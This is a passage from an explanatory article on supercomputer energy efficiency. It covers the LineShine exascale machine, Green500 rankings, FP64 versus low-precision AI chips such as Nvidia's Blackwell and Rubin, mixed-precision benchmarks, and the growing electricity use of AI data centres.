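The same paper puts the matrix unit's peak at about four times that of the core's ordinary vector instructions. Without matrix units, the LX2 would peak at about 15 trillion FLOP/s.

Each LX2 also has 32 GB of fast memory in its package, which can deliver about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 GB of ordinary memory outside it. The fast memory is too small to hold the HPL matrix. LineShine's run lasted about four and a half hours, which at its speed implies a matrix of roughly 11 petabytes. The machine's fast memory totals about 1.5 petabytes, so most of the matrix must have been stored in the slower memory and passed through the fast memory in blocks. The LX2 has a separate engine that copies data between the two kinds of memory while the cores calculate. The network interfaces are in the same package and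 can read both kinds directly.

The published figures also show roughly where LineShine loses efficiency. At its peak speed and 690 watts, an LX2 would reach 87 GF/W. LineShine ran HPL at 80 percent of its peak, which lowers this to 70 GF/W. The 45,360 processors would draw 31.3 megawatts (MW) at 690 watts each, but the whole machine drew 42.2 MW. Other equipment, such as memory and networking, used the remaining quarter, which lowers the figure to 52 GF/W. This split is approximate because the processors may have drawn more or less than 690 watts during the run.

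LineShine fits the explanation for why accelerators are efficient, because its LX2 chip shares their low clock frequency, matrix units and nearby memory, though it can also run an operating system. How well this design works depends on the program. In a June 2026 report on LineShine, Dongarra describes ways to use the matrix units for work that is not naturally matrix multiplication, such as updating each point of a grid from its neighbours. These methods can use more than 40 percent of the units' capacity, about half the share of peak speed that LineShine reached on HPL.

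### One exaflop within 20 megawatts

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set a target of one exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) within 20 MW, which requires 50 GF/W. Titan, the world's fastest machine in November 2012, ran at 17.59 petaflops on 8.2 MW. Subramaniam and colleagues calculated that a machine that met the target would have to be 56.8 times as fast as Titan but could draw only 2.4 times as much power.

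The paper extended its trend line for the five most efficient machines and predicted an average of 5.78 GF/W in 2018 and 6.93 in 2020, a factor of 7.2 below the target. The forecast was far too low. TSUBAME3.0 had already reached twice the 2020 figure by June 2017, and the leader in November 2020 reached 26.2 GF/W. The paper assumed that efficiency would grow by the same amount every year, but the growth compounded. Koomey's law, which the paper cites as a doubling every 1.57 years, would have given too high a forecast, with the top five averaging 77 GF/W in 2020.

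An earlier forecast was also too pessimistic. According to Benhari and colleagues, Kogge and Dysart projected in 2011 that only machines with accelerators would reach an exaflop by 2024, and that they might need up to 100 MW. Frontier became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 in June 2022, and in 2023 it ran at 1.194 exaflops on 22.7 MW, or 19.0 MW per exaflop.

These are the June 2026 figures for four of the five exascale machines, based on data from TOP500:

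| Machine | Speed (exaflops) | Power (MW) | MW per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |

All four need less than 20 MW per exaflop, but only JUPITER draws less than 20 MW in total. The fifth machine, Aurora in the United States, has GPUs but is far from meeting the target. It ranks outside the top hundred of the Green500, so it must need more than 37 MW per exaflop.

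### Total power and carbon emissions

Better efficiency has not reduced the power the largest machines draw, because their owners have used the gains to build much faster machines. BlueGene/L, the fastest machine in November 2007, drew 2.3 MW, while LineShine draws 42.2 MW. LineShine is about 4,600 times as fast but only 254 times as efficient, so it needs 18 times as much power.

Benhari and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that the average electricity use of the leading TOP500 systems was almost constant until 2018 and then doubled by 2022. Carbon emissions rose less, because many countries' electricity became cleaner. The total energy use of the ranked machines was still rising, according to a 2025 paper.

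Manufacturing adds to these emissions, but estimates of how much are rough. In a table, Benhari and colleagues put Fugaku's manufacturing emissions at 142,761 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and those from seven years of electricity at 376,992 tonnes. They also say that manufacturing a supercomputer causes about as much carbon as running it for a year, but these figures make Fugaku's manufacturing equal to more than two and a half years of electricity. The emissions per component given in the paper's text add up to only about 73,000 tonnes, which matches one year of use at the carbon intensity assumed there. The table's manufacturing figure therefore looks about twice as high as it should be.

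Few sites publish the data needed for a full carbon account. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025) therefore used EasyC, a tool that needs much less information, to estimate emissions from running and manufacturing the machines on the November 2024 TOP500 list.

Benhari and colleagues also asked how much computing would be compatible with the European Union's goal of cutting emissions by 55 percent by 2030. They projected that machines would perform 5.37 times as many calculations per kilogram of carbon dioxide in 2030 as in 2022. With 45 percent of the 2022 emissions, that would allow about 2.4 times as many calculations. But they also expect supercomputers' average speed to keep doubling every two years, which would make them 16 times as fast after eight years. Their limit is stricter than the EU's because they apply the full 55 percent cut to 2022 emissions, while the EU's target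 is relative to 1990. Even without any cut, emissions would rise if the amount of computing grew 16-fold and calculations per kilogram only 5.37-fold.

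## How far does the ranking describe the energy cost of AI?

The Green500 measures double-precision (FP64) arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. Companies train and run AI models mostly on numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need much smaller circuits. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, and a standard 16-bit number has 11 significant binary digits, compared with 53 for an FP64 number. A chip can therefore fit about twenty 16-bit multipliers in the space of one FP64 multiplier.

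In Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt AI data centre, 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs would reach a peak training speed of 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, or 14,000 billion per watt. In FP64, the same GPUs would peak at about 1.3 exaflops, or 13 GF/W, half the efficiency of the machine ranked 100th on the June 2026 Green500. Both figures are theoretical, and the thousandfold gap between them comes entirely from the difference in precision.

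### How chip design has followed AI

The table compares the peak speeds of single chips, based on their makers' specifications. The low-precision figures are for ordinary ("dense") matrices. Makers often quote higher figures for "sparse" ones, where the chip can skip zeros.

| Chip | FP64 (teraflops) | 16-bit (teraflops) | 4-bit (teraflops) | Power (watts) | FP64 per watt (GF/W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
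| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 67 | 989 | – | 700 | 96 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 33 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.4 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 1,400 | 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 35,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| AMD MI300A | 123 | 981 | – | 550 | 223 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | not published | not published | not published | – |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the FP64 and power figures for the two Blackwell chips. The 1,800-watt figure for Rubin is Nvidia's assumption in its own comparisons. AMD says the MI300A can briefly draw 760 watts. At that power, its FP64 figure would drop to 161 GF/W.

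Between Hopper and Rubin, Nvidia raised 16-bit speed per watt by 57 percent, while FP64 speed per watt fell by 81 percent. In the most extreme case, Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia gave up nearly all of Blackwell's FP64 capacity and made 4-bit arithmetic 50 percent faster, but 16-bit arithmetic no faster. Nvidia has not abandoned FP64, though. Rubin restored most of the FP64 capacity that Blackwell Ultra had lost, and Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing business, called FP64 a "requirement", according to *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025).

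AMD now makes separate chips for AI and for scientific computing. Its MI355X does 16-bit arithmetic more than twice as fast as the earlier MI300A but peaks at only 78.6 teraflops in FP64, according to AMD. The MI430X is meant for science, and AMD expects it to go into Discovery in the United States, Alice Recoque in France and Herder in Germany. The first chips should ship in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*. These machines could well raise the top Green500 score, but AI data centres will mostly use other chips, so a higher score would be weak evidence of their efficiency.

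### A newer chip with a lower score

Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing has two recent machines on the June 2026 list. Nano4-b uses the newer B200 but scores lower, at 31.5 GF/W, than Nano 4, which uses H200s and scores 36.8 GF/W.

The specifications would suggest a much wider gap, with the H200 nearly three times as efficient as the B200 in FP64. The machines' core counts help explain why it is narrower. TOP500 counts each GPU's processing blocks as cores, 132 for an H200 and 148 for a B200, and adds the CPU cores. The totals fit 1,760 H200s in Nano 4 and 144 B200s in Nano4-b, which gives these figures per GPU:

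| | Nano 4 (H200) | Nano4-b (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| HPL speed per GPU (teraflops) | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| Share of the GPU's FP64 peak | 69% | 90% |
| Whole machine's power per GPU (watts) | 1,258 | 1,139 |

Nano 4 made poor use of its GPUs and drew far more power per GPU than their rated 700 watts. Nano4-b drew less power per GPU than the B200's power limit, even with its CPUs and network included, probably because HPL leaves the low-precision circuits idle.

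The machines also differ in that Nano 4 has Intel CPUs and 12 times as many GPUs, which lowers its efficiency, while Nano4-b has Nvidia's CPUs and faster links between GPUs. Nano 4 is also the least efficient H200 machine in TOP500's top hundred. The most efficient, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Vader, reaches 58.3 GF/W, 85 percent more than Nano4-b. The chips' specifications also put the B200 behind the H200, but the size of the gap remains uncertain because Nano4-b is the only B200 machine in the top hundred. For AI, the B200 would probably be more efficient, because it has 47 percent more 16-bit speed per watt.

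### The same machines in low precision

HPL-MxP, a variant of HPL, is closer to the arithmetic of AI. It does most of its work, factorising the matrix, in low precision, which gives only a rough solution x. It then calculates the remaining error, b − Ax, in FP64, uses the rough factors to find a correction, and repeats these two steps until the answer is as accurate as HPL's. The score is HPL's operation count divided by HPL-MxP's shorter run time.

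TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) includes HPL-MxP speeds but no power figures for those runs. The last column of this table therefore assumes that each machine drew the same power as on HPL.

| Machine | HPL (GF/W) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | HPL-MxP at HPL power (GF/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 60.9 | 16.7 | 563 |
| JUPITER | 63.3 | 7.92 | 502 |
| Frontier | 55.0 | 11.4 | 463 |
| Aurora | 26.2 | 11.6 | 300 |
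| LineShine | 52.1 | 7.92 | 188 |

LineShine is twice as efficient as Aurora on HPL, but Aurora is 1.6 times as efficient as LineShine on HPL-MxP. El Capitan is 17 percent more efficient than LineShine on HPL and three times as efficient on HPL-MxP. Only a large error in the assumption about power would overturn either result. The assumption matters more for El Capitan and JUPITER, whose order also reverses but which are only 12 percent apart. El Capitan's HPL-MxP run also used 3 percent fewer cores than its current HPL entry.

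LineShine ran HPL-MxP 3.6 times as fast as HPL. IT-Online attributes this small gain from low precision to the machine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. At the other end of the range, CHIE-4, a B200 machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, ran HPL-MxP 24.4 times as fast as HPL.

Even HPL-MxP is an imperfect stand-in for AI. Like large-scale training, it reuses each number many times after loading it from memory. But a chatbot writing an answer has to read much of the model from memory for every token (a word or part of a word), so its speed and energy use can depend more on memory than on arithmetic.

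### Emulating double precision

Chips with little FP64 hardware can produce FP64 results by emulation. The Ozaki scheme splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces on low-precision units, then scales and adds the results. In decimal, for example, 1,234 × 5,678 becomes four products of two-digit numbers: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. Each long multiplication takes many short ones, but emulation can still be faster on a chip that does short multiplications hundreds of times as fast as long ones.

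Nvidia (2025) reported that a simulation of about 1,000 silicon atoms ran 1.8 times as fast with emulated FP64 as on FP64 hardware and gave identical results. For Rubin, Nvidia claims 200 teraflops of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication, six times the chip's native speed. Early work on the scheme used 8-bit integer units. Rubin's 8-bit units can do only 250 trillion operations per second, too few for 200 emulated teraflops, so its emulation must rely mainly on other low-precision formats.

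The TOP500's rules require double-precision operations and ban mixed precision. This clearly rules out HPL-MxP results, but it is less clear whether it rules out emulation. Emulation can give every multiplication FP64 accuracy, so there is no rough answer to refine, but the hardware does most of the arithmetic in short formats. A literal reading of "double-precision operations" would exclude emulation, though it might be allowed if the phrase refers to accuracy.

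Whether the organisers accept emulated results matters a great deal for Nvidia's chips. At 1,800 watts, Rubin would reach 111 GF/W with emulation, a little above the H200's 96, but only 18 GF/W without it. If they did accept them, the Green500 would start to reward low-precision hardware, and its scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

### The missing AI clusters

Most large AI clusters never appear on the list, because submission is voluntary and an HPL run occupies a whole cluster that could be earning money. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* that running HPL "becomes a distraction" for privately owned clusters. Others appear on the TOP500 without the power figure that the Green500 needs. Microsoft's Eagle, for example, ranks seventh with 561 petaflops, but its power entry is blank.

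Eagle's core count fits 14,400 Nvidia H100s, so each contributed about 39 teraflops on HPL. At that rate, about 500,000 H100s would match all 500 machines on the November 2026 list, which together reach 19.57 exaflops. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity to equal more than 15 million H100s. That is about 30 times the number needed to match the list. The comparison is crude, because the estimate counts newer chips by their speed at AI work rather than in FP64, but it shows that the list now covers only a small part of the world's computing.

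Colossus, a cluster owned by the AI company xAI, is absent from the TOP500 but could have topped it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. If its chips performed as well as Eagle's on HPL, Colossus would reach 7.8 exaflops, 3.5 times LineShine's speed, but it needed seven times LineShine's power.

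Fewer new machines are also joining the list. In November 2026 there were 27, a record low and 5.4 percent of the machines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). 翁 reports that the organisers attribute the slowdown to growth moving to "AI factories", large data centres for AI. They also see a shift from capability systems, which tackle single huge problems, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once.

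This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the list, which leaves out machines that were not submitted. The chips may be another reason. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, uses Nvidia's GH200, which first led the Green500 in June 2024. Laboratories that need FP64 have little reason to buy Blackwell, and some may be waiting for better chips.

### Measuring AI directly

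The simplest way to estimate the efficiency of AI hardware without HPL is to divide a chip's peak speed by its rated power. Epoch AI did this for leading AI chips and found that efficiency improved by about 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. The 8-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's chips rose 3.4-fold from Hopper in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, a slightly slower pace. The Green500's top score rose by only 17 percent over about the same period.

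Whole clusters have improved more slowly than chips. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that speed doubled every nine months and power every year, which implies that speed per watt doubled every three years. The efficiency of the Green500's top hundred doubled faster, every two and a half years between 2012 and 2026. The periods differ, and the AI figures rely on peak speeds and often on estimated power, so the comparison doesn't establish which field improves faster. But it suggests that AI supercomputers have not stagnated as the top of the Green500 has.

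Benchmarks that run real AI models avoid the problem of peak speeds. MLPerf Power, developed by a group from more than 20 organisations, measures the energy that whole systems use on standard AI tasks. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand et al., 2024) analyses 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from tiny sensors to data-centre machines. The benchmark's tasks change as AI models change, which keeps it relevant but makes it hard to build a long record like the Green500's.

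*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung et al., 2025) measured the energy that 40 generative model architectures used to answer requests under realistic conditions, across six kinds of task. Automatic tuning sometimes saved more than 40 percent of the energy without changing what the model computed. So even with the same hardware and model, energy per answer can vary by more than the efficiency gap between the first and fiftieth machines on the Green500.

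Chipmakers prefer to measure AI efficiency in tokens. Nvidia claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for its Vera Rubin racks as for the Blackwell generation when both run the language model Kimi K2 Thinking. Peak 4-bit speed per watt rose only 2.3-fold between the two chips, so most of the claimed gain must come from elsewhere, such as memory, networking, software and the choice of test conditions. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly each user wants an answer. In a similar comparison of eight-GPU servers, Nvidia used sparse arithmetic for Rubin and dense arithmetic for Blackwell.

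### Efficiency and total electricity use

AI's electricity use has kept growing despite better efficiency. 翁 cites Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the power needed for each quarter's additions still grows by about 80 percent a year.

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). LineShine would use 0.37 terawatt-hours if it ran at full HPL power all year, less than a thousandth of that. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects the total to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters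 of the increase. That forecast depends on how many chips companies install and how heavily they use them, which the Green500 does not measure.

### What the list still offers

Despite these gaps, the Green500 is more consistent and transparent than most AI data. It has used the same benchmark since 2007, names each machine, and publishes speed and power for most of the leading ones, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Sites also have to follow written rules on what to measure. Figures for AI clusters often come from company announcements or from multiplying the number of chips by their rated power.

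Some AI operators take part, and their entries can improve those estimates. Gefion, a Danish machine built for AI, drew 1,753 kilowatts on HPL, and its core count is consistent with 1,528 H100 GPUs. That is 1,147 watts per GPU, 64 percent more than the H100's rating of 700 watts. An estimate based only on the GPUs' rated power would have missed over a third of the machine's power during that run. Training an AI model would load the machine differently, but it would still need the CPUs, memory, network and fans that account for much of the extra power.
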